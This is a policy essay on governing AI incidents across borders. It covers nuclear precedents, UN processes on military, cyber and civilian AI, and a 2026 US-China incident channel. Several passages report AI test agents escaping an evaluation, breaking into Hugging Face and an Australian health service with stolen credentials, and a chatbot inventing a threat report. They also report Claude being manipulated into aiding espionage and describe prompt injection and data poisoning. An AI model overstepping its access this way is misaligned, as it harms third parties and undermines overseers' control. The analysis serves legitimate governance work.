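Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has studied why the United States sometimes helped its rivals make their nuclear weapons and material safer, and sometimes did not. His cases involve the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), his main finding is that the decision to help depended on both the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. Complex technology is hard to share without close technical cooperation, which can expose each side's secrets.

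The best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. American officials told the Soviet Union about the idea during the Cold War, and they could explain the principle without handing over a design. Later locks were built deep into the weapons, so explaining how to fit one would have meant discussing the weapons themselves.

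Cooperation went much further after the Soviet Union collapsed. American and Russian weapons laboratories spent years improving the protection of Russian nuclear material. Some of their scientists had met in 1988, when the two countries measured each other's nuclear tests. A smaller exchange between American and Chinese laboratories began in the mid-1990s but ended after a US congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing weapon designs. The American and Chinese governments later opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit group, strategic competition has since derailed their official work on nuclear security, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

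These cases are few, and the United States offered the help in all of them, but they suggest that governments should put experts in touch before help is needed. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws the same lesson. It also warns that American technical help might advance China's AI as well as make it safer, and considers incident reporting and risk management procedures safer subjects.

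That advice fits Ding's finding, because a government can report an incident without revealing how a model works. It would not help much with the hardest problems. To stop agents like OpenAI's from leaving a test, two laboratories would probably have to compare training methods and monitoring tools, which are more like the later locks than the original idea.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

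Proposals for governing AI often use nuclear governance as a model. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body for AI similar to the IAEA. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the IAEA among the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI, because they combine legal commitments with independent inspection.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material, whereas nobody can measure an AI system's capabilities comparably. An AI agency modeled on the IAEA might therefore lack the kind of evidence that makes the IAEA's findings credible. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found other common objections: AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, private companies lead its development,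 it changes faster than institutions do, and governments lack the shared sense of danger that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

The physical difference between nuclear material and AI models is the most serious problem for applying safeguards and security rules to AI. Under the IAEA's categories, 2 kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium requires the strictest protection. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and if someone steals it, the owner's stock shrinks. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The physical protection convention requires states to return stolen material once they recover it, but returning a copied file would achieve nothing if the thief had kept another copy.

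Some researchers would therefore control the advanced chips that developers use to train models. Chips are physical, and few companies can make them. Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control if governments concentrated on hardware and prepared the methods early. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controlling them does little once a model's weights are public. Chip controls also don't prevent accidents with legally trained models.

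Inspection has limits even when the material can be counted. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that an Iranian opposition group, rather than the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. Inspectors later confirmed violations, but the agency could only report Iran to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

Hatz defends the analogy between nuclear technology and AI by arguing that nuclear history supplies concepts, examples of failure and precedents for ambitious proposals. She doesn't claim that the technologies are alike. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Rival countries would probably see an AI plan that locked in one country's lead the same way.

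Much of this argument concerns safeguards, and the critics are largely right about those, but the rules on accidents transfer better to AI. A state can keep a contact point open and warn others when an incident may affect them without counting its models or letting inspectors in. The 1986 convention covers private companies, so it is no obstacle that companies lead AI development.

Deciding which AI failures should trigger a report is hard. "A radioactive release that may cross a border" is fairly clear, but an AI failure might be a false answer, a deleted file or a break-in. Governments could start with effects that are easy to recognise, such as an AI agent entering a computer system in another country without permission. One of the works Hatz reviewed similarly advises AI developers to decide in advance which events they must report. A rule on unauthorised access across borders would have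 covered the Hugging Face break-in if the victim had been foreign, whether or not anyone had intended it. It would have missed the false report about the Chinese ship, which never left the American military's own systems.

It would also depend more on honesty than the nuclear rule does. Swedish instruments detected the radiation from Chernobyl without Moscow's help, but Hugging Face needed OpenAI's help to learn whose agents had broken in.

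## Where United Nations processes place AI weaknesses and misuse

The United Nations divides its work on AI mainly by who uses a system and for what purpose, whereas nuclear law sorts incidents largely by cause. The UN holds separate talks on military AI, cybersecurity and civilian AI, so an incident can fall under several of these processes or none.

The false report about the Chinese ship fits none of these UN processes well. The talks on military AI could consider the planned boarding, but if the chatbot was a commercial product, its training may be outside their scope. The UN's new scientific panel could study why chatbots invent facts, but not what happens when armed forces rely on chatbots. The cyber talks deal with harmful activity in computer networks, but no one had broken into a network.

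### Military AI in the General Assembly

Until 2024, governments discussed military AI mostly in smaller groups outside the UN, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Only North Korea and Russia had opposed it in the earlier committee vote, the United Nations reported. Such resolutions are non-binding recommendations.

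The UN General Assembly's resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) applies to military AI systems from before their design to their retirement. It "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". The dangers it lists include an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and the spread of AI to armed groups. These are effects, like the risks in half of the UN disarmament institute's taxonomy. The resolution mentions biased data as a cause, but not malfunctions, attacks on AI systems or misuse.

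The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Only 31 of the 193 member states, including China and Russia but not the United States, replied in time for his report. A year earlier, a similar request about autonomous weapons drew 73 replies, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They suggest that governments' positions on other military uses of AI are less developed.

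The UN Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) includes the causes missing from the resolution. It lists malfunctions, design flaws, unintended behaviour, "vulnerability to cyberattacks and data poisoning", automation bias and heavy reliance on outside suppliers among the technological risks. A separate heading on misuse covers cyberattacks and disinformation, including forged recordings. The report therefore groups a system's weaknesses together, whether or not anyone exploits them, and separates them from the use of AI as a weapon. The list summarises what "several States" wrote, so it does not show that governments in general agree on this division.

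Some governments wanted a legally binding framework, while others thought new rules were premature. Some proposed a working group open to every state, but others opposed any new UN process for now. The Secretary-General supported a dedicated process.

On 1 December 2025 the Assembly settled for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, approving them by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, voted against, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports American diplomats' objection that the text could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. According to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* (Bjertén and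 Varella, 2025), the diplomats also called deciding the future of AI at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty". A three-day discussion could not have decided that, so they were presumably objecting to what might follow it.

The exchanges took place on 15–17 June 2026. The agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), began with a session to establish "a shared baseline" for the discussion. According to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), many participants warned that AI speeds up decisions in combat, which leaves people less time to think and makes errors and malfunctions more dangerous. Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, but agreed on none. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. The United States, whose forces had used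 the Maven targeting system in Iran only months earlier, did not attend.

South Korea's ambassador proposed that governments prepare follow-up steps for the Assembly's autumn session. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, considers a permanent forum possible but difficult, because the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a convention on conventional weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to hold more talks. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from countries such as the United States and Russia weakened the text of the agreement, which left open whether any future measures would be binding. The talks concern weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, so they would not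 cover the ship incident or the espionage run through Claude.

### AI in nuclear command and control

On the same day in December 2025, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. Mexico had proposed the resolution, which passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

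In this resolution the UN General Assembly covers failures and attacks in a single sentence. It warns that AI's technical limitations, including "the potential for malfunction, exploitation or intrusion", could produce hallucinations and misleading outputs, and that these might lead to the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The grouping is sensible, because an officer looking at a false warning has the same few minutes to decide, whether it came from a fault or a hacker. The sentence is less accurate about bias. It describes automation bias as affecting training data and algorithm design, but automation bias is a tendency in a system's users, so better data would not cure it.

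All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, so the opponents were not defending launches by machines. Klare links the American vote to the government's general resistance to international controls on AI. France and Britain must have had a different reason, because they co-sponsored the resolution on military AI that the United States opposed.

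The resolution's wording may be part of the explanation. It calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, while in 2024 China and the United States had affirmed only human control over the decision to use the weapons. A government could keep that narrower promise and still let AI sort warning data with little supervision. The ship incident shows why the difference could matter, because people kept control of the decision to board but based it on a false report.

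### The cyber norms

The UN's cyber process covers hacking by states in peacetime, including hacking with AI. It is based on eleven voluntary norms that government experts agreed on in 2015 and the General Assembly endorsed that year. Two are directly relevant to weaknesses in AI. Under one, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of supply chains and to prevent "harmful hidden functions" in products. Under the other, they should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities in information and communications technology (ICT) and share information about remedies.

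Another of the norms would help in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. Under this norm, states should consider all relevant information about an "ICT incident", including the difficulty of finding out who was responsible. It applies whether or not a hostile person was involved. In 2024, governments also set up a worldwide directory of contact points for serious cyber incidents. If unknown AI agents broke into a state's foreign ministry, the state could use the directory to ask another government for help before accusing anyone.

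The UN norms discourage states from damaging critical infrastructure but do not expressly forbid spying. If a Chinese state group did run the 2025 espionage campaign through Claude, China could argue that stealing data alone broke none of the norms. The norm against knowingly letting others use one's territory for wrongful acts would not help much either, because it applies only if the act is wrongful.

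From 2021 to 2025, a working group open to all states discussed how to apply and develop these rules. Its chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the group had held 11 substantive sessions and adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025, according to a UN transcript. The report's passage on threats names AI as a technology that may make malicious activity faster and better targeted, and may create new vulnerabilities. The passage covers both misuse and attacks, but the group did not agree on any new norm on AI.

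The working group's successor is a permanent body called the Global Mechanism, which governments planned to start in 2026. States welcomed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5*. The mechanism decides by consensus and has one group for specific security problems and another for helping countries build their skills. Neither group is dedicated to AI, though the first could take it up.

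Some specialists think this is enough for now. Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025), in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, a report for the Paris Peace Forum, argue that governments should check whether existing cyber rules can cover hostile uses of AI before writing new ones. They think AI mainly makes attacks faster and more frequent and lets more people attempt them, while the aims and targets stay much the same. That describes the espionage campaign well. But they deliberately leave out malfunctions, and the Hugging Face break-in was a malfunction that looked like a cyberattack. They also prefer "adversarial" to "malicious" to avoid having to prove intent, yet they still require a deliberate harmful purpose, which a victim would have to establish before knowing whether the approach applied.

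### When a manipulable model counts as a vulnerability

The reporting norm does not define an ICT vulnerability. The best argument for including models that attackers can manipulate is that the results are often the same as those of an ordinary software flaw. An email assistant that follows a hidden instruction to forward private messages leaks them, as a badly written mail program might. Software companies already treat some of these cases as vulnerabilities. In June 2025 Microsoft gave a standard vulnerability number to a flaw in its Copilot assistant and fixed it. The flaw could have let an attacker extract a company's data with a single email.

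One objection is that a vulnerability is normally a defect in a particular product that its maker can repair, whereas prompt injection is a weakness of language models in general. A developer would learn nothing new from a report that "language models can be manipulated". But if a report showed that a certain assistant forwards mail without asking its user, the developer could add a check, even if the model remained easy to fool. The norm therefore works better for the whole system, including the tools and permissions around the model, than for the model alone.

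Whether the norm covers a manipulation may also depend on what the manipulation achieves, because the norm aims to reduce threats to ICT and to infrastructure that depends on it. The false cover story used to get Claude to help with hacking would count, since it led to break-ins. A trick that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison would expose a serious weakness, but it threatens people rather than computers, so a government could reasonably say that the norm does not apply.

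The norm is even harder to apply to a chatbot that invents facts without anyone interfering with it. The analyst's chatbot may have had a flaw that its developer should know about, but the norm was written for weaknesses that others could exploit. Someone could exploit a tendency to misread cargo lists by writing a misleading one, but if "vulnerability" covered every error for that reason, routine reports would crowd out urgent ones.

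Data poisoning fits the supply-chain norm better, because a backdoor is a harmful hidden function even when it is in a model's weights rather than in code. On the published evidence, the norm's provision on hidden functions would not cover DeepSeek's susceptibility to hijacking, because nobody has shown that the company hid anything. The first half of the norm might still apply, since it covers the steps governments should take so that users can trust the security of products.

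If governments treated a manipulable model as a vulnerability, no one would be obliged to report it, because the norms are voluntary. But a government would have an agreed reason to ask for information without accusing the developer's country of an attack. Expert guidance from 2021 also encourages legal protection for researchers who look for vulnerabilities, and those who study AI would benefit if governments accepted that the guidance includes it.

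### The scientific panel and the global dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed, without a vote, on the terms for two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and reports on AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and others to compare policies. Bruun and colleagues note that both must concentrate on non-military uses.

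The panel's mandate is otherwise broad. "Risks" can include unreliable answers, data poisoning and fraud with cloned voices, and the panel can study them without classifying them as safety or security issues. It is meant to give governments useful reports without prescribing policy. The dialogue has a more practical purpose, which includes sharing lessons and could extend to lessons from AI incidents. But its main aims are development and narrowing the AI gap between rich and poor countries.

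Excluding military uses may have helped governments agree, but the agreement did not last. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, over strong American objections, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

In late November another committee approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI, but by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the legal news agency RAPSI (РАПСИ), reports that Russia proposed the draft, which supports the panel and the dialogue. Some countries may have voted against it because of its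 sponsor or wording, so the result is a poor measure of support for the panel. Russia's sponsorship does show that it is willing to promote UN work on civilian AI while resisting binding rules on military AI.

### Civilian models in military hands

The division between civilian and military AI is hard to apply to a model like Claude, which its developer sells to both office workers and armed forces. The 2024 resolution counts procurement as part of a military system's life, so it presumably covers a model once a defence ministry buys it. By then, the developer has trained the model on web pages that an attacker may have poisoned. The panel could study the poisoning but not its effects on a battlefield.

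In his 2025 report, the Secretary-General calls the possible integration of civilian AI into the military "a growing cause for concern" and urges governments to examine how the two are merging. The UN processes have nevertheless remained separate. The following table shows where these processes would probably place five incidents. The entries are interpretations of the mandates, since no UN body has ruled on such cases. The second, fourth and fifth incidents are hypothetical.

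| Incident | Military AI talks | Cyber process | Panel and dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's false report leads to plans to board a Chinese ship | Yes | No | Only the chatbot's faults in civilian use |
| A company's test agents break into a foreign ministry | No | Yes, though no person intended it | Yes |
| A state group spies with Claude | Only if the group is military | Yes | Unclear |
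| An army buys a commercial model that someone has poisoned | From the purchase onwards | Yes | Until the army uses it |
| A civilian intelligence agency's chatbot invents a threat, and its government expels diplomats | No | No | Unclear |

The espionage entry depends on whether a civilian or military service did the spying. Russia's foreign intelligence service is civilian, but the hackers known as Sandworm work for the country's military intelligence agency. If both used the same AI model in the same way, only Sandworm's operation would be a military use, though the victims would see little difference.

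The hypothetical case of the expelled diplomats may fall outside every UN process. It involves no armed force and no intrusion, and governments might well refuse to let a panel on civilian AI examine their intelligence agencies. Yet it involves the same safety failure as the ship incident and could do lasting harm to relations between two countries.

The gap is smaller in practice than in the mandates, because diplomats in the military talks can read the panel's reports. If the panel found that chatbots often misread cargo lists, a defence ministry could draw its own conclusions. But nobody is responsible for examining what would happen if one flaw in a popular model affected several armed forces at once. The UN Security Council could do so, since its mandate covers any threat to peace. It held formal meetings on AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Bruun and colleagues report that the last of these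 covered misuse and loss of control but was not meant to produce a decision. Any of the Council's five permanent members, which include the leading AI powers, can veto its resolutions.

### Diversion and misuse of civilian AI

Disarmament specialists have tried to reach the civilian side by addressing engineers directly. They are concerned about diversion, in which technology made for peaceful purposes reaches people who use it to do harm. UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (2025) aims to help AI practitioners assess and reduce the risks of diversion and misuse "by irresponsible actors". This approach comes from arms control, where the usual worry is that a working product will reach the wrong customer, so it is less suited to products that are dangerous because they do not work properly.

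*Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a report from a joint SIPRI and UNODA project, drew on more than 200 experts. Following Zwetsloot and Dafoe, it divides the risks into misuse, accidents and structural risks. It also criticises the way the UN separates civilian from military AI. Negotiators of the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation largely avoided discussing how people might turn civilian AI into weapons, because military uses were outside its scope. Diplomats in the weapons talks looked only at what militaries were developing.

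Boulanin and colleagues cover system weaknesses in several places. They mention prompt injection under misuse, as an example of how AI lets people without programming skills carry out cyberattacks. Under structural risks, they include the danger that outside firms hired to label data might let someone plant malicious material. They list invented facts and loss of control under accidents. An engineer who wanted to protect a model from attack would have to collect the relevant passages, much as they would with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

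They also judged that technical failures in most civilian uses would usually have no immediate effect on peace and security. They worried mainly that false information from chatbots would gradually erode trust until a government could no longer calm public demands for retaliation after a major cyberattack. That was reasonable in November 2025. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents showed that a failure in a civilian company can look like a hostile attack within hours, although the victim was not a foreign government.

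Boulanin and colleagues propose that developers look for such risks during research and design. The largest companies already do some of this, but smaller firms told the project that military or criminal uses of their products were rarely a top priority. They therefore want governments to set minimum standards and pay for independent testing. Testing would help with both weaknesses and misuse, provided the testers look for unreliable behaviour as well as dangerous abilities.

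The paper's definition of misuse would cause trouble in a negotiation. It covers deliberate uses that a technology's creators did not intend and would consider undesirable or harmful. One example it gives is the use of commercial drones in the war in Ukraine, against the wishes of the Chinese manufacturer DJI. By this definition, a Ukrainian soldier who uses such a drone to defend his country is misusing it. The Pentagon would also be misusing Claude if it used the model in fully autonomous weapons over Anthropic's objections, but using another company's model in the same weapons would not be misuse if that company agreed. Governments are unlikely to let a supplier's preferences decide which military uses are legitimate.

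## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The UN's directory of cyber contacts gives a government someone to call about a network break-in, but not about a false report from an AI system that sends aircraft towards a foreign ship. The two countries have published very little about how their channel will work, and have not said whether a government must know an incident's cause before reporting it.

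### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first round in New York in September. China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats had already held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, so the New York round was new partly because trade negotiators led it.

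On 20 September, during the New York talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), he presented this as a means of communication rather than a treaty. The United States kept chip export controls out of the talks, although China wanted to discuss them. Chinese officials did not respond publicly to the proposal.

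Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced in a fact sheet that the two countries had agreed on a "communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The next day, China published a nearly identical text that referred to "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference may be only in vocabulary, but if American officials take "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced models, they might not count an ordinary chatbot's misreading of a cargo list as an incident.

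In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said either government should be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models.

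Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. He could oppose global regulation and still support the channel, because exchanging warnings does not restrict what anyone may build.

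The next day Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military decisions, and neither report mentions the incident channel. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

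### What is agreed and what is undefined

Both governments have confirmed that they want a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents. Both also expected another round of talks in November. Other details come from only one side or the other.

The Chinese accounts put more emphasis on people who abuse AI, while Bessent spoke mainly about the models themselves. In September Xi spoke of guarding together against "the misuse or malicious use of AI", and Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to prevent its misuse and abuse, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). A Chinese official might therefore expect a warning if criminals used an American model against Chinese banks, while an American official might be thinking of runaway test agents. Bessent's phrase about a country's own models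 could cover both cases.

Neither the United States nor China has said who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). They also have not published a deadline for sending a warning or a requirement to answer one.

A second channel may soon open. The two countries' armed forces agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). An officer with news of a mistaken boarding would then need to know which channel to use. The simplest solution would be for each channel to accept any message and pass it on.

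### Two Cold War agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In September 1971 they signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. It required each to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create such a risk. Each also had to report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they created the same risk.

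The governments were to send urgent messages over the hotline, a teleprinter link they had opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The agreement also required each country to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory toward the other. Either government could ask for information about other unexplained nuclear incidents, but the text did not expressly require a reply.

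The agreement's record is mixed, and part of that record may still be secret. In October 1986 an explosion near Bermuda crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told President Reagan before making the accident public, a great improvement on the Soviet Union's disclosure of the Chernobyl accident five months earlier.

When a warning system gave a false alarm, the government that ran it decided whether the risk was serious enough to report, and once the alarm had passed it could easily persuade itself that it was not. In November 1979 American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because someone had fed exercise data into the live system. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, later complained to President Carter. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav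 Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. That incident became public only in the 1990s.

The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea dealt with much more frequent trouble, as American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years. In 1967, an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. Under the agreement, commanders had to stay clear of the other side's ships and could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at them. The navies exchanged information on collisions and other incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them.

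Serious incidents became less common, and the yearly meetings continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Naval officers ran the arrangement with little publicity, and all had an interest in not losing ships to collisions. The arrangement did not end deliberate confrontations. In 1988, Soviet vessels bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about the right to sail there.

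The main terms compare with the 2026 channel as follows:

| | 1971 agreement | 1972 agreement | 2026 AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained nuclear incident that could lead to war; certain warning-system alarms | Collisions and other incidents at sea | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", undefined |
| Operator | Mainly the hotline between governments | Naval attachés | Not announced |
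| Deadline | Immediately | None for incidents; usually three to five days' notice of dangerous activities | None published |
| Duty to reply | None stated | None stated, but yearly meetings | None published |

### What should trigger a report

The two governments could limit the AI channel to accidents, so that neither has to accuse the other. But the sender would first have to establish that the incident was an accident. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed about a week to do that, and a government would probably want its own investigation as well. The victim might blame the wrong country before these investigations finish.

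A channel only for hostile acts would have the same delay. Worse, most messages would be accusations against the other side, because no government would use the channel to report its own spying. It could still help when both governments faced a common enemy, for instance if criminals stole access to an American model and used it to attack Chinese hospitals.

The 1971 agreement avoided the delay by including unexplained incidents. A similar rule for AI would require a report of any serious event, even if nobody yet knew the cause. A government could first report that an AI system appeared to be operating in the other country's networks and that its owner was trying to stop it, then send an explanation days later. This design is the best of the three because a government is most likely to misread an incident before anyone can explain it. The nuclear accident convention of 1986 also separates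 the first warning from the explanation.

A duty to report every unexplained intrusion would overwhelm the channel's operators with trivial cases, because attackers and test agents probe networks constantly. The governments could limit the duty to serious effects, such as unauthorised AI activity in government networks, hospitals or power grids, or false warnings that have already caused armed forces to move.

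Some incidents would still go unreported. Suppose *p* is the chance that the other government will notice an incident and misread it, *L* is the loss if it does, and *c* is the cost of a warning in embarrassment and secrets. If a warning reliably prevents the misreading, a self-interested government will send one when

p × L > c

With invented values of 1,000 for the loss and 20 for the cost, a government will warn if *p* is above 2 per cent. If officials believe that nobody outside has noticed, they will keep quiet, as governments generally did about false nuclear alarms. They may be wrong, which is one reason to agree on a duty to warn beforehand rather than leave the choice to embarrassed officials.

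### Proposals since 2021

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out many confidence-building measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The measures included talks between experts, shared testing standards, areas closed to autonomous weapons and strict human control over nuclear launches. Horowitz and Scharre also proposed a version of the 1972 naval agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft.

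That proposal would need some adaptation for autonomous vessels. A captain can agree not to aim guns at a passing ship, and if he does so anyway, his superiors can ask him why. Engineers would have to build the rule into an autonomous vessel, and its owner might be unable to explain its behaviour. Reports of strange behaviour would therefore be more useful at first than reports of broken rules.

Later proposals extended these ideas from weapons to general-purpose models. A 2023 workshop organised by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, considered crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, and joint exercises. In 2025 the UN disarmament institute and RAND favoured some form of incident reporting.

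The proposals of 2026 deal more with how a channel would operate. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing recommended named contact points, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. He argued that the countries need not trust each other first, only accept that they share certain vulnerabilities. Agreed classes would help if they ranked incidents by severity rather than cause, because classifying by cause would require operators to wait for an investigation.

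Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Christopher LaRoche drew on the Cold War in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to EconoTimes, he warned that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack if the two have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common idea of how to respond. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the same EconoTimes article, suggested starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

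The channel will not work unless companies tell their governments about AI incidents. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, considered the private sector's absence an important gap. Before the September talks, American officials reportedly planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, according to Stanciuc. However, the September announcements include no such arrangement.

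### The ship incident in a hypothetical channel

Even if the channel had existed in the spring of 2026 and covered any serious event involving AI, it would probably not have stopped the operation. While American planners believed the report about the ship, they would have seen no AI incident to declare. They could have asked Beijing about the cargo, as American officials did in the Yinhe affair, but asking might have warned a guilty crew.

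The channel would have become useful once American officials discovered the mistake. They could have told China that aircraft near a named ship had responded to a false report, that the operation was over and that the ship was free to continue. They would not have needed to mention signals intelligence, the analyst's command or the chatbot. If no one in China had noticed the aircraft, they would have been tempted to say nothing, and a warning might have started a dispute.

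The United States would have had a much stronger reason to send a message if troops had already boarded. It could then have admitted within hours that the search was based on an error, before China settled on a different explanation. Mentioning AI in the first message might have been unwise, because it could have sounded like an excuse. China would have needed to know at once that the United States had made a mistake and was withdrawing.

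### The Hugging Face break-in in the same channel

If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, and the dates had been the same, the company would have shut them out on 13 July. Under Bessent's formula, in which a government reports incidents involving its own models, the United States could have warned China on 19 July at the earliest, because that was when OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity in their own network. The warning would have come at least six days after the company shut the agents out, even if OpenAI had told the government immediately.

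A channel that also allowed questions could have been much faster. On 13 July Chinese officials could have sent Washington the times of the intrusion and the addresses of the computers involved, and asked whether any American laboratory recognised them. The victim's records would have included the name of an OpenAI server. American officials could have called the company that day, and it might have found the agents' files nearly a week sooner. The 1971 agreement's right to ask for information is therefore worth copying, preferably with a deadline for a first answer.

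The United States could have given a useful reply by saying only that the agents probably came from a private company's test, that the company was stopping them and that the government had not ordered the intrusion. It could have kept secret the model's name, its training and the flaws in OpenAI's software store. OpenAI should have sent details of the stolen credentials directly to the victim, because a foreign government that received them could have used the credentials.

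A channel between the United States and China would leave other countries uninformed. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened patients' records. Australia, an American ally, was unlikely to mistake this for an attack by the United States, but India or Russia might be more likely to make that mistake after a similar intrusion.

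### Objections and replies

A government could use the channel to pass off spying as a test gone wrong. The reply is that an early notice can still be informative if innocent governments send one more often than guilty ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a victim at first thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. An innocent government warns before anyone accuses it 60 per cent of the time, and a guilty one does so 20 per cent of the time. After an early warning, the probability of an accident is

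(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

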